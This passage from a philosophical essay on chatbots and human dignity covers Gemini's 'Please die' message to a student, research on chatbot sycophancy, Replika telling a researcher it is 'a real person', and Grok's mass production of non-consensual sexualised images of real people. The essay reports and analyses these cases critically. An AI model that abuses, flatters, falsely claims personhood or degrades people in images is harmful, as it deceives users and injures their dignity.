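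These are good reasons to doubt that Gemini humiliated Reddy, but they don't support a rule that only human beings can humiliate. If a man with Tourette's syndrome involuntarily shouts "pig" at a woman on a bus, she may be hurt, but once she learns about his condition, she probably won't think that he has degraded her, even though he is human. And if Martians landed and herded people into pens as vermin, it would be strange to tell the prisoners that this wasn't humiliating because Martians aren't human.

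Whether an insult harms dignity depends on whether its source can regard someone as beneath them. Current chatbots probably can't, but a future system might, and Margalit's rule would then be wrong about it.

### Meaning without intention

Etinson also rejects the rule, though he is writing about dementia rather than machines. If blind chance can degrade someone by taking away a mark of standing, presumably a chatbot can too.

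Reddy, however, lost no mark of standing, and nobody seems to have thought less of him. This kind of degradation is easier to imagine in public. Suppose a teacher shows a chatbot's comments on the classroom screen, and they describe one girl's essay as the work of an idiot. The class laughs and calls her "the idiot" for the rest of the term. She has lost standing, but only because the other children joined in. The chatbot set off her humiliation in the way a gust of wind might set off a man's by blowing off his wig.

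A better argument uses Etinson's point that public conventions help settle what an act expresses. A man who tells a sexist joke to a female colleague expresses disrespect for her even if he has no idea that the joke is sexist. If his joke can express disrespect without any contempt on his part, perhaps Gemini's message can too, since "Please die" has a clear public meaning.

But words can have meaning without anyone using them to say something. In *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) distinguish a sentence, a string of words that speakers of the language understand, from an utterance, something a speaker does in a particular situation. A phrase book may contain the sentence "Your brother is a thief", but its publisher hasn't accused anyone of theft. The man who told the joke, however, did say something to his colleague.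 We hold him to the conventions because he can learn them, and once someone explains the joke, he should apologise.

It isn't clear that Gemini said anything to Reddy in this sense. What an act expresses also depends on the reason for it, as with the two men who didn't visit their mothers in hospital. If the dominant view of chatbots is right, there was no reason, callous or considerate, behind Gemini's message.

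The obvious objection is that, unlike a phrase book, the message was addressed to Reddy, "You and only you". But a card in a shop may be addressed to "the best dad in the world", and it doesn't praise any particular father until someone sends it. Apart from the fact that he was human, the message contained nothing specific to Reddy, and it would have suited any other user equally well. (Even that detail was unusual. Margalit's typical humiliator treats people as less than human, whereas this message seemed to hold being human against him.)

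The comparison with the card also supports part of the argument from convention, since someone who sends a cruel card insults the recipient even if he picked it up without reading it properly. So if anyone counts as having *sent* Reddy the message, its public meaning may be enough to make it an insult.

### Feeling insulted by a machine

Alberts and colleagues think that how a user feels treated matters morally in itself, whether or not the system can intend offence. They consider it a mistake to focus too much on what a system can intend.

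They draw on research known as "computers are social actors", which has found that people apply human social norms to machines even when the machines hardly resemble humans. In one early study, people rated a computer's performance more highly when it was present than when it wasn't, as if they didn't want to be rude to it. In a more recent study by Alberts and other researchers, people described self-checkout machines that had shamed them in public for not scanning things properly, and a notification that had congratulated them on a minor achievement. They knew that neither the machine nor its designer necessarily meant to offend them, but they still tended to describe the machine itself as rude or patronising.

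So people can feel insulted by something that they know has no attitude towards them, just as they can be frightened by a horror film while knowing they are in no danger. But the feeling can't show that a machine has violated anyone's dignity, any more than Colin's feelings showed that his manager had insulted him when she was talking about her nephew. Feeling insulted is a welfare harm, and that is reason enough for developers to try to prevent it.

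An experiment could measure how much the hurt depends on believing that a person wrote the words. Researchers could give two groups of students the same scornful comments on their essays, telling one group that a lecturer wrote them and the other that a chatbot did. If both groups were equally upset, the hurt would probably be a reflex. If the first group were much more upset, people would seem to care where an insult comes from, as Margalit's view suggests they should.

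Reddy may not be a good example of felt humiliation. He and his sister talked about fear and panic, and in their published remarks neither said the message had made him feel small. He said it "seemed very direct", which suggests he reacted to it mainly as a threat. Statman's psychological account in *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* implies that Reddy was humiliated only if the message threatened his self-respect. Nothing he told reporters suggests that it did.

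### The people behind the chatbot

If a chatbot can't be disrespectful itself, perhaps the people who make or use it can be disrespectful through it. The philosopher Dina Babushkina, whom Alberts and colleagues discuss, thinks a robot can show disrespect only in this way, by revealing the attitudes of the people responsible for it. Alberts and colleagues find this view less useful for large language models, because the designers can't fully control what the models generate.

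They are right that Babushkina's view doesn't make Gemini's message an insult from Google. Probably no one there had heard of Reddy, and the company had filters that were supposed to prevent disrespectful and violent conversations. It would also be a mistake to blame the millions of people whose writing the model learned from. Some of them were no doubt full of contempt, but they didn't write the message, and no one else used their words to insult Reddy.

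Margalit can deny that machines humiliate people, but he should accept that an institution can humiliate people through a chatbot. In a passage that Steven Lukes quotes in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, Margalit says that "we can ignore the subjective intentions of the humiliators" when judging whether the actions of clerks, police officers and other officials are degrading. (Lukes points out that Margalit isn't consistent about this, since he also objects to pity as a humiliating *motive* for charity.) A benefits office can therefore humiliate applicants even if every clerk is only following the procedure. If the clerks' attitudes make no difference, then replacing them with a chatbot that follows the same procedure shouldn't make a difference either.

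Lukes thinks it is often hard to tell whether an institution or an individual is responsible for a humiliating remark. Margalit himself gives the example of professors, who may be speaking for their university or only for themselves. The question is easier with a chatbot in one respect, because a chatbot has no private opinions to blame. If an airline's chatbot calls a passenger a waste of resources, nobody can say that it was speaking only for itself.

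Google disowned the message by saying that it violated company policies. A company can fairly do this when a human employee breaks its rules. If a clerk calls a customer a stain on the universe, he is responsible for the insult, and his employer is responsible only for hiring and supervising him badly. But when a company disowns a chatbot's message, there is no one else who sent it. Reddy could still complain, perhaps rightly, that Google built or tested Gemini carelessly. That would be like complaining about a nail in a loaf of bread, where the baker may have been negligent but hasn't shown contempt for anyone.

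But carelessness can turn into contempt. Etinson says that a government that fails to make public buildings accessible shows disregard for disabled people, even if the failure is an oversight. Forst says that people who could put a bad situation right but ignore the victims' claims also violate dignity.

Suppose two companies discover that their chatbots abuse about one user in a million. The first company's engineers spend months looking for the cause without finding it, and the company writes to each abused user to apologise. At the second company, a manager notices that nearly all the complaints come from non-paying users and tells the engineers not to bother because "these people should be glad of what they get". Both chatbots go on abusing users at the same rate, but only the second company has shown contempt for its users. The manager would have shown the same contempt if the chatbot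 had been deleting people's files, so the contempt has nothing to do with the wording of the insults.

Reddy told CBS News Detroit that he wanted tools like Gemini "held responsible". That can only mean holding the people behind them responsible, since a chatbot has no money to pay damages and can't be sorry. In its statement to CBS News, Google gave an explanation and made a promise but did not apologize. The company acted on the complaint, so it didn't treat him as Forst's powerful people treat the poor. Still, Google's word "non-sensical" was a grudging description of what had happened to him.

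### Insults to order

People can also deliberately make a chatbot insult someone. Developers often let other businesses, known as operators, build services on their models and give the models standing instructions. Suppose a lender instructs its chatbot to call anyone who has missed a payment a "sponger". When a woman asks for another week to pay, the chatbot grants the extension and calls her a sponger.

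This is much milder than what Gemini wrote, but it is a much clearer attack on dignity because the insult comes from the lender, which chose the word and the people who would receive it. The chatbot only delivered it. The manager who wrote the instruction need not feel contempt. He may have used shame only because he read that it makes people pay faster, just as Anderson and Pildes's legislators only wanted to please their voters. The woman's position makes the insult worse. Reddy could close the window and forget about Gemini, but the woman can't sort out her debt without using the lender's service, and she may be afraid that she will lose the extra week if she answers back.

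Operators' instructions are often vaguer than this. If the lender had only told the chatbot to be firm, and the model had produced "sponger" without being told to, the manager wouldn't have chosen the insult. He would be responsible for it if he read the transcripts and decided to change nothing. If he never read them, he might just be careless, although a lender that never checks how its chatbot treats people in debt probably has little respect for them.

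Other people want a chatbot to insult them. Suppose a man asks one to be merciless about his poems, and it compares them to the verses in cheap greeting cards. Consent is more effective here than in the dwarf-tossing case, because Wackenheim could permit the customers to throw him, but his permission couldn't change what they thought of him. If current chatbots have no attitudes, the man with the poems doesn't have to worry that the chatbot looks down on him or enjoys insulting him, as a friend might.

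His request only covers what he asked for. If the reply goes on to mock his stammer, he is in the same position as Reddy, with an unprompted insult that nobody sent. A person can also ask for something that is bad for them. Someone who asks a chatbot every evening to tell him that he is worthless may come to believe it, and a developer would have good reason to make the chatbot decline. But the reason would be his welfare. (Whether he also degrades himself by asking is a further question.)

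A sensible rule against demeaning users therefore has to specify who can set it aside. In their list of duties, Alberts and colleagues say a chatbot shouldn't treat users as subordinates, for instance by using baby talk, "unless asked to". The rules for how chatbots should behave towards users in *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) are likewise all defaults that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play.

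It makes sense to leave this decision to the user, because the rule exists to protect the user. The man can give up his protection against mockery for an evening, but the lender can't give up the woman's, just as a hospital's finance director can't consent to an operation for a patient. An operator could still run a comedy service whose chatbot insults everyone, as long as people knew this when they joined, because joining would then be a way of asking for the insults.

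According to CBS News, Google's filters are supposed to keep its chatbots out of disrespectful discussions. If they worked perfectly, they would have protected Reddy, but they might also have kept the man from hearing the truth about his poems. A filter that looks for abusive words will also miss disrespect expressed in friendly language.

### Friendly condescension

Alberts and colleagues call disrespect of this kind covert. Their examples include changing the subject when the user has said something important, giving help that nobody needs, and offering praise or pity in a patronising way. One imagined message reads "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" Whether such a message is offensive depends on who receives it. Congratulations on walking to the kitchen might delight a man who has just had a hip operation but annoy someone who walks easily.

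To explain what is wrong with covert slights, they set out three duties for a chatbot: to affirm users' sense of autonomy, competence, and self-worth. They base these partly on philosophical accounts of respect and partly on a psychological theory that people lose motivation and well-being if they don't feel in control of what they do, capable of doing it, and connected to others. They prefer this foundation to the inherent worth or dignity of human life, which they consider contentious. Psychologists can also measure whether people's needs are met, while nobody has managed to measure inherent worth.

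This makes disrespect look like a welfare harm. If chatbots should avoid condescension because it makes people feel incapable, the explanation doesn't need to mention dignity, as Macklin would expect. But that explanation fails when people enjoy the condescension.

Suppose a care home sets its chatbot to talk to every resident over eighty as if they were four years old. Ada, a retired pharmacist, asks whether she can take two medicines together. The chatbot answers correctly and completely, beginning with "What a clever girl to ask!" She is lonely, and the compliment cheers her up. She feels no less capable or in control than before. Yet most people will think the home is treating her in a way no adult should have to put up with, and that her enjoyment makes it sadder.

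Alberts and colleagues could still object to the home's chatbot, because they also say that respect means behaving in ways that suggest a proper regard for someone's humanity. Baby talk doesn't suggest that, whether or not Ada likes it. This part of their account explains what is wrong more convincingly, but it doesn't depend on the psychology. They take it from the same philosophical tradition they hoped to strengthen.

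Ada's case also fits what Lukes calls ascriptive humiliation, which is mistreatment people suffer because of what they are, such as old, female or black, rather than anything they have done. He gives discrimination as its more overt form and says that it may be deliberate or "unconsidered and routine". Nobody at the home needs to have a low opinion of Ada in particular, because somebody decided that everyone over eighty should get baby talk. Gemini's message to Reddy was much crueller, but it didn't single him out for anything about him.

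It can be hard to tell whether a phrase is patronising or just cheerful. According to Lukes, Margalit suggests presuming that vulnerable minorities are right about whether gestures directed at them are humiliating. This is a reasonable starting point for a designer, who could ask a few dozen people in their eighties what they think of "clever girl". Their answers would not settle the question, because people like Ada will say they are fond of the phrase and the other residents may disagree.

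Chatbots often flatter their users, at least in tests by Huang and colleagues. They took real messages to ChatGPT, rewrote some to make bad replies more likely, and checked how 26 recent models responded. The models broke the rule against unsolicited praise in 54 per cent of the checks for it. The best results are improving quickly. Across all the rules, including those against pretending to be human and giving way to users who are wrong, xAI's Grok-3 failed 67.3 per cent of the checks, while Grok-4.7, released 19 months later, failed 13.8 per cent.

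The researchers chose messages that had already drawn bad replies from older models, so these figures don't show how often chatbots flatter people in ordinary use. They used another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to judge the replies, though the ranking hardly changed with other judges. The tests didn't measure insults, so they don't show whether messages like the one Reddy received have become rarer.

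Most flattery isn't degrading. A chatbot that calls a dull question fascinating has given an inaccurate answer, and the user can ignore it. Huang and colleagues mention that chatbots flatter so often partly because developers train them on people's ratings, and people tend to rate flattering replies highly. A developer may not realise this at first. But if it finds out and keeps the flattery because flattered customers stay longer, it is deliberately managing people who came for an honest answer. Those customers have some reason to feel insulted, even though the replies were complimentary.

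Condescension that nobody chose can come to express contempt in the same way. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives shorter and simpler answers to people who write in a regional dialect, a pattern it learned from its training data without any engineer intending it. At this point it is a fault, and the people who received the simpler answers have mostly lost some useful information. If the developer then learns that a fix would take two engineers a month, and leaves the fault in place because it decides that people who write like that won't notice the difference, the simpler answers come to express contempt for them.

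## Complaining to, confiding in and being treated by a chatbot

Most chatbot users never receive a message like the one Gemini sent Reddy. They get patient, courteous replies, and many are courteous in return. Van der Rijt and colleagues think that some of these friendly exchanges also offend human dignity, and that users do this to themselves by showing a machine a kind of respect it can't return. Their paper appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* a year later.

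### The authority to make a claim

The argument relies on Darwall's account of second-personal standing, which he illustrates with a man standing on a woman's foot. She could point out that her pain is bad and would stop if he moved. That is a reason for anyone to help, including a bystander who could push him off. Or she could demand that he get off her foot. This gives him in particular a reason to move, which depends on her authority to make the demand. If he doesn't move, she can hold him to account.

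Darwall thinks that such a demand also presupposes that the man can recognise her authority, move because she has it, and answer for himself if he refuses. A ladder can do none of this, so nobody seriously demands an apology from one that falls on their foot. *AI and the Second Person Standpoint*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises Darwall's view as saying that morality arises where people make demands of one another and recognise what they owe. Equal dignity then consists largely in everyone having the authority to take part.

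### Caligula's horse

In outline, the argument about chatbots goes as follows.

1. A person's dignity consists largely in second-personal standing.
2. People respect this standing by recognising one another's authority, so the respect has to be mutual.
3. Everyone has a duty to respect their own dignity as well as other people's.
4. Someone who shows this kind of respect to a thing that can't recognise their authority in return breaches that duty.
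5. Current chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that such recognition requires.
6. People often behave towards chatbots in ways that show them this kind of respect.
7. Therefore, these people debase themselves.

Step 4 is the least obvious. Its most vivid support in the paper is an example about the Roman emperor Caligula, who, according to ancient historians, planned to make his horse a consul. If he had made senators defer to the horse, they would have had to honour an animal that could never acknowledge a claim of theirs. That seems degrading, even though the horse would have had no low opinion of them and standing up when it walked in wouldn't have hurt.

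One of the paper's cases is a complaint to a helpdesk. Suppose a phone company has charged Marta twice. She tells its chatbot that this is unfair and that she expects an apology, and the chatbot replies that it is truly sorry. Her complaint makes sense only if she is talking to someone who can accept that she has a right to complain. If step 5 is true, the chatbot can't accept that she has this right or be sorry, so Marta has treated it as a partner in a moral exchange that it can't take part in.

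If Marta had instead typed a simple command, such as "refund duplicate charge, 3 May", she would have used the chatbot much as she uses a cash machine, without treating it as having any authority.

Van der Rijt and colleagues also discuss people who ask chatbots for advice or use them as companions. The argument probably fits companionship better than the helpdesk, since people usually confide in someone whose opinion of them they care about.

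### Better off and still debased

Van der Rijt and colleagues claim that the offence remains even if the user benefits. Suppose Marta gets her refund in a minute, when a human clerk would have kept her on hold for forty. None of the seven steps is about how she feels or how her life goes, so the refund doesn't weaken the argument. She may also have chosen the chatbot freely. If the argument is sound, a person can offend against her own dignity while gaining in welfare and losing no autonomy.

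The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *What Should We Do About Chatbots?* raises a similar question about people who choose a chatbot over a human therapist and end up less anxious or depressed. It asks whether such results show that machines should join a fellowship we had thought was only for humans. The results don't show this, because a sleeping pill can also make someone less anxious, and that is no reason to include the pill.

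Denise, the patient under anaesthetic, also suffered an offence without any noticeable loss, but a porter had treated her with contempt, and nobody has treated Marta that way. Marta's case would therefore separate dignity from welfare even more completely, but it is also harder to believe. Most people judge that something was wrong in Denise's case before they hear any theory. Few would say the same about a woman typing a complaint in her kitchen, so the conclusion about Marta depends entirely on the premises.

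### Two weeks with Replika

Some evidence about what such exchanges are like comes from a study of Replika, a companion app that its website advertises as "The AI companion who cares". The app grew out of a chatbot that one of its founders, Eugenia Kuyda, built from a dead friend's text messages. In *Missing the human in AI*, Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) studied the app by autoethnography, a method in which researchers use their own experience as data. In September 2023 each of them opened a free account, talked to a Replika for about two weeks and kept a journal. They drew their questions from philosophy, law and human-computer interaction research, then analysed the journals together.

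The chatbot told one of the three researchers, "We are a real person in your phone". When challenged, it agreed that it wasn't human but claimed to be a digital being with emotions. It also proposed dancing and sharing cookies. Another researcher asked for an ordinary selfie and got a blurred "romantic" one, with a prompt to pay for a subscription. All three knew how such systems work, but they still caught themselves wondering what the chatbot meant. One felt so sorry for her muddled avatar that she bought it some jeans. She also told her partner that she would be down to dinner in a minute, then stayed online for another half hour.

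Monti and colleagues conclude that, despite some positive uses, this technology risks dehumanising people by "inviting, demanding or conditioning" emotional engagement and attention that it cannot, by its nature, return. They describe at least three connected ways this happens. Replika gives users an imitation of humanity in exchange for real care and sincerity, and so indirectly treats them as less than human. People who get used to it may come to expect less of friendship and love, and may treat others accordingly. Replika is also part of a wider trend of replacing people in care and companionship. Monti and colleagues are more favourable to systems that help people deal with one another, such as the Habermas Machine, an experimental program that helps people debating a controversial topic understand each other.

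The journals show that someone can know what a chatbot is and still feel sorry for it. But the three academics set out to see whether "dehumanisation" fits a product, and they are unlike its typical customers, many of whom are lonely and want a companion. They also used a free version from 2023, and chatbots have become much more fluent since. Two weeks was too short to show whether anyone came to expect less of friendship.

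The claim that Replika harms dignity comes mainly from the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another. Monti and colleagues quote the care ethicist Sarah Clark Miller, who holds that nobody can be said to have dignity without relations to other people. That would explain why a relationship with no other person in it is a poor substitute. But it also implies, awkwardly, that a prisoner in solitary confinement loses dignity as his visitors stop coming.

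### Therapy without a therapist

Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren (2026), in *Is Automated Therapy Dignified?*, take a more favourable view of confiding in a machine. They use Killmister's distinction between personal, social and status dignity to ask how automated therapy might damage or support dignity, but they don't define dignity itself.

Suppose a firefighter has panic attacks and would be ashamed to tell anyone. Talking to a human therapist would violate one of his own standards and so damage his personal dignity, but talking to a chatbot might not. Van der Rijt and colleagues object that a chatbot can't recognise the person talking to it. This inability appeals to the firefighter because it means a chatbot can't think less of him.

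He has this advantage only while his secret stays with the chatbot. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren cite a study of 578 mental health apps, 44 per cent of which shared personal health information with third parties. If his colleagues found out, he would lose social dignity too. Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren think that careless handling of his data would disrespect his status as a patient even if nobody found out.

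Access also matters, because human therapists are scarce and long waits can keep people from living by standards they care about. But a patient who needs to practise respecting other people's boundaries may do worse with a chatbot therapist that is available at any hour.

Citing van der Rijt and colleagues, Nuñez Hernández and Lundgren also ask whether a system that can't empathise gives patients the response they are owed as patients or as human beings. They answer that replacing people with machines may harm patients' dignity, because human contact is sometimes essential, but that adding machines to human care needn't. They complicate this with the example of a therapist who makes fun of his clients after work. His fake care is arguably more disrespectful than a machine's, because he actively disrespects his clients, while the machine only fails to respect them. They use the example to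 argue that we should compare the machine with the therapists people actually get, not to argue for automated therapy.

They mainly conclude that automated therapy may bring benefits in every respect they considered, but that it also has risks and problems and much depends on context. They add that long-term reliance on fake relationships may be undignified if these replace or preclude genuine ones. This is cautious, but more useful than a single verdict, because the technology could be the firefighter's first step towards help but could also keep another patient from ever seeing anyone.

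They treat the self-debasement argument as a concern to weigh. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) uses similar criticism to advise designers against making users feel pushed to treat a chatbot as a real moral partner. Both apply the criticism without testing its premises, some of which are open to doubt.

### Whether politeness ascribes authority

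According to step 6, people show chatbots the kind of respect that recognises authority. Politeness is weak evidence of this. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) reports earlier findings that people become less polite to AI as a conversation goes on, faster than they do with other people, and that they take a more direct and authoritative tone with it. Even if being polite to a chatbot did recognise its authority, users would seem to stop recognising it quite quickly.

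The Prindle Institute (2025) suggests that some users are also polite to a chatbot in case it is conscious. It discusses a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "you never know", and compares these users to Pascal, who thought it prudent to behave as if God exists. Such politeness allows that the chatbot may be someone, but it is closer to taking a precaution than to showing deference.

*Should we be polite to AIs?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Love of All Wisdom, gives a reason for politeness that doesn't depend on the chatbot's status. It argues that people who swear at ChatGPT are speaking as themselves, not playing a character as they might in a video game, and that they shouldn't make a habit of such abuse. This resembles what *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality* calls the moral cultivation argument. Someone who is polite for this reason is looking after her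 own character and, if anything, showing self-respect.

But some behaviour does go beyond manners. Suppose a woman skips her exercises for a week, begs her fitness chatbot to forgive her, and can't relax until it does. She has treated the chatbot as if it had the authority to absolve her, so she looks much more like the senators. Marta is somewhere in between. She may have been arguing with the chatbot as if it were responsible, or using it to send a message to the phone company, as people use a complaint form. The company is run by people who can answer her, so writing to them doesn't debase her.

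A deeper problem is that step 4 seems to apply to people who plainly aren't debasing themselves. Nora, whose cognitive disability means she accepts no norms, can't hold anyone to account. Suppose her carer knocks before coming in and apologises for having cold hands. The carer is showing respect to someone who can't return it, and that is admirable.

Van der Rijt and colleagues could answer that Nora, unlike a chatbot, can suffer and be wronged, so the carer's respect isn't misplaced. That is surely right, but it makes the test whether there is anyone to respect, rather than whether the respect is reciprocated. They could amend step 4 to say this, and it would still apply to chatbots if nobody is there. But showing respect to nobody sounds more like a mistake than a debasement. A man who mistakes a shop mannequin for a person and apologises to it looks silly, but he hasn't failed in a duty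 to himself.

### Playing along

A user who takes a chatbot for a person has made a mistake, perhaps one that its makers encouraged. A user who knows better seems to have a different defence, that she is only pretending. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) found that heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika form strong bonds with the chatbots while denying that the chatbots are real persons. If deceived users aren't to blame and the others don't mean it, it is hard to see which users debase themselves.

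Deferring to something is usually harmless if you know what it is and are free to stop. Knowing alone isn't enough, as the senators show. They knew the horse was a horse, but deferring to it still degraded them because they weren't free to treat the bow as a joke in the Senate. A senator who bowed to the horse in its stable to make his daughter laugh would have lost no dignity.

What starts as pretence can also come to shape how someone lives. The researcher who bought jeans for her Replika did it because she felt bad for it, although a child might dress a doll for the same reason. It would be more worrying if a man turned down a job in another city because his chatbot companion said it would feel abandoned, while still insisting that it was all a game. He would be letting the chatbot make decisions about his life, whatever he said he believed about it. Even then, a friend would probably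 worry first about what he was missing, which is a matter of welfare.

In *Should Men Be Ashamed of Their AI Girlfriends?* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Isaac Shur sees almost the opposite danger. The men he criticises enjoy fine-grained control over a sycophant that can't refuse them, rather than submitting to a machine. He thinks this signals a desire to treat women as objects, even when the role-play is respectful. He has more sympathy for lonely users, and for women with AI boyfriends, who often say they are retreating from men who treated them badly. One of the researchers who used Replika similarly found it "proprietary and controlling" to design the companion she would spend time with.

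Shur's inference is too quick, because someone who sets a chess program to its easiest level doesn't necessarily want his friends to lose on purpose. Some men may use a companion app because they know they couldn't treat a woman that way. The charge becomes more plausible if a man starts to resent his wife for having opinions. But then he offends his wife's dignity rather than his own, so an argument about self-respect doesn't describe what he is doing.

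### The emperor's part

It would be unfair to blame the senators, who might have died for refusing. It was Caligula who used the horse to degrade them. Marta risks far less, but her phone company may have left her no way to complain except to a chatbot. Van der Rijt and colleagues themselves warn that growing pressure to deal with chatbots threatens human dignity. That pressure comes mostly from the organisations that install them.

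Suppose a landlord puts up a complaints box that empties into a bin, and a tenant posts a careful letter about the damp. She has addressed a claim to something that can't recognise it, just as step 4 describes, but she has no reason to reproach herself. The landlord has shown that he doesn't think her complaints worth reading, and he would have shown this even if she had never written.

A chatbot that can refund Marta's money is less like that box than like the coin-return button on a vending machine, with an apology added. Many complaints need only a refund. But suppose Marta wants to know why the company ignored her last three letters. She needs an answer from someone who can take responsibility for it. If the company sends all such questions to a chatbot and no employee ever reads them, it has arranged never to answer her. Forst's view that we owe people a justification for what we do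 to them explains why this is wrong, whether or not Marta has done anything wrong herself.

The same arrangement may be less insulting when the motive is different. A charity with two employees might use a chatbot at night because callers would otherwise get no reply. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) notes that an elderly person may feel humiliated when a robot takes over personal tasks, as if they were less worthy of human care, and that such reactions vary between cultures. Whether that feeling is justified depends partly on why the robot took over.

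With companion chatbots, the firm's power is greater and harder to see. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, points out that these relationships involve three parties: the user, the AI system and the provider. The provider decides how the companion responds, and can change or end it at any time. In February 2023, Replika's owner removed sexual role-play from the app, and users came back to companions they described as "cold" and "distant". If a friend turns cold, you can ask him why and expect him to answer for it. Asking the companion was useless, because the company had made the change and wasn't part of the conversation.

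Lange concludes that it is wrong, other things being equal, to design interactions that cultivate the norms of personal relationships while the provider keeps this power, because the design creates expectations that the arrangement can't sustain. This argument doesn't depend on what chatbots are, so it would still hold if they turned out to have feelings. It is also fairer to users than the self-debasement argument. But it mainly shows that providers have unaccountable power over emotionally exposed people. Lange's complaint would still apply to a provider that used that power with care and explained each change to its customers, though it would be hard to find contempt in that provider's conduct.

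Firms also influence how readily people treat a chatbot as a person. Cooperman (2026), in *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, objects to developers training an inanimate model to say "I" and to claim that it "likes" a user's idea. The explanatory notes to the Council of Europe's convention on artificial intelligence, quoted by Monti and colleagues, warn against anthropomorphising AI systems "in a way which interferes with human dignity". Marta would have had less reason to talk to her chatbot as a person if it had replied "Refund issued" instead of saying that it was truly sorry, a small change that would have required nothing of her.

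### Whether a chatbot could be degraded

People swear at chatbots and order them to grovel. Whether this can degrade the chatbot depends on what gives anyone dignity. On the reciprocity view, a being has dignity if it can recognise other people's claims and answer for what it does. If step 5 is true, current chatbots have no dignity to violate. A future machine might have it, since the view doesn't require a human body.

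Some philosophers doubt step 5, arguing that if a system shows every functional sign of understanding, we have no good reason to think it lacks understanding. But even if they are right, chatbots may not have second-personal standing, because a system could understand a demand perfectly and still be unable to treat it as binding.

On Killmister's theory, people confer human dignity on someone by counting them as a member of the human community, and some members, such as Nora, can't follow its norms. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly defines dignity as an especially weighty kind of respect that society owes to an entity because of its "collectively enacted status as a person". If a status of this kind is enough, a chatbot could gain dignity without any change in how it works, as long as people created the status and took it seriously.

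The two views differ on what would follow if everyone in Rome, not just Caligula, accepted his horse as a real consul. If status comes from acceptance, the horse would have a consul's dignity. A senator who refused to stand for it would insult it, and those who stood would no more debase themselves than people do when they stand for a sloppy judge. On the reciprocity view, those who stood would still be debasing themselves, but nobody would notice.

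Suppose a country gives chatbots a protected status, and a man makes one repeat that it is garbage. If the chatbot has no welfare and no will of its own, he can't have harmed its welfare or autonomy. If he has still degraded it, then harm to dignity doesn't have to involve either.

But he has probably not wronged the chatbot. Many countries give their flag a special status, and a person who burns it may insult the nation but does not wrong the flag. Giving something a special status can make mistreating it an affront to the people who honour it, but the thing itself can probably be wronged only if it is someone. Nora meets that condition even though she feels no shame, because her life can go well or badly. If this is right, only a being with a welfare or a will can be degraded, although Denise's case suggests that degrading it need not set back either.

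## Sexualised images made with Grok: people degraded by means of a chatbot

People can also use a chatbot to degrade someone who isn't part of the conversation. In late December 2025, the social network X began letting users alter photographs of real people with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many users had Grok undress the people in the photographs, mostly women, and its account posted the results publicly.

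The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, studied a slightly longer period, from 29 December to 9 January. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated in that time. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, a count reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That 65 per cent share scales up to about three million sexualised images, including some of men and children.

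The two estimates for women agree fairly well. The Center's was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Center's estimate of 23,000 images of children is less precise because it rests on only about a hundred images in the sample, and chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

We can't tell from the totals how many people these users wronged. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so the totals may include pictures that users altered of themselves. But even if nine in ten of the sexualised images were harmless, 300,000 would remain.

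Musk first laughed at the altered images, according to Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026). On 3 January he warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. NDTV Profit's *Musk’s X Probed By UK Over Grok’s Thousands Of Sexualised Images* reported that by 9 January the company had limited the tool on X to paying users, though it was still free on the separate Grok app. On 14 January X announced measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. The separate app reportedly went on undressing people afterwards. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still on the platform.

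The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation on 12 January, and its case page still gave no outcome in August. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treated that case as undecided on 3 December. The Commission had already fined X 120 million euros, but for other breaches, such as its blue checkmarks. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies.

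Some of the people depicted have also sued. Dupré describes a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, who allege that abusers made illegal sexual material of one of them from her high school yearbook and homecoming photographs. Photographs like these are innocent, so people couldn't have protected themselves just by being careful about what they posted.

### Telling the harms apart

Suppose Ingrid, a town councillor, votes to close a car park. An angry resident has a chatbot turn her official portrait into a realistic picture of her undressed, and posts it under the council's announcement. Ingrid can't sleep for a week and loses a client from her accountancy practice, which are welfare harms. She also never agreed to the picture and can't get the copies back, which is an autonomy harm. And the resident has responded to her vote as a councillor by presenting her as a body to look at, in front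 of people she has to work with.

A sceptic like Macklin will say that this last complaint repeats the other two in more solemn words. It can't just repeat the complaint about consent, because the resident could have put Ingrid in a space suit without her consent, and nobody would think he had attacked her dignity. But Macklin could reasonably reply that people care far more about who sees them undressed than about who imagines them as an astronaut, so the undressed picture overrides a more important choice.

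A fairer comparison keeps the picture the same. Suppose Ingrid uploads her portrait to a shop's app to see how she would look in a coat. Because of a fault, the app makes a picture of her in a swimsuit and posts it on the shop's public page, where her neighbours see it for an hour. Now suppose instead that the resident made the same picture to put her in her place, and posted it where the same neighbours saw it for an hour. In both cases she was equally embarrassed, had not consented to the picture and had no control over it. The shop owes her an apology, but only the resident seems to have attacked her dignity.

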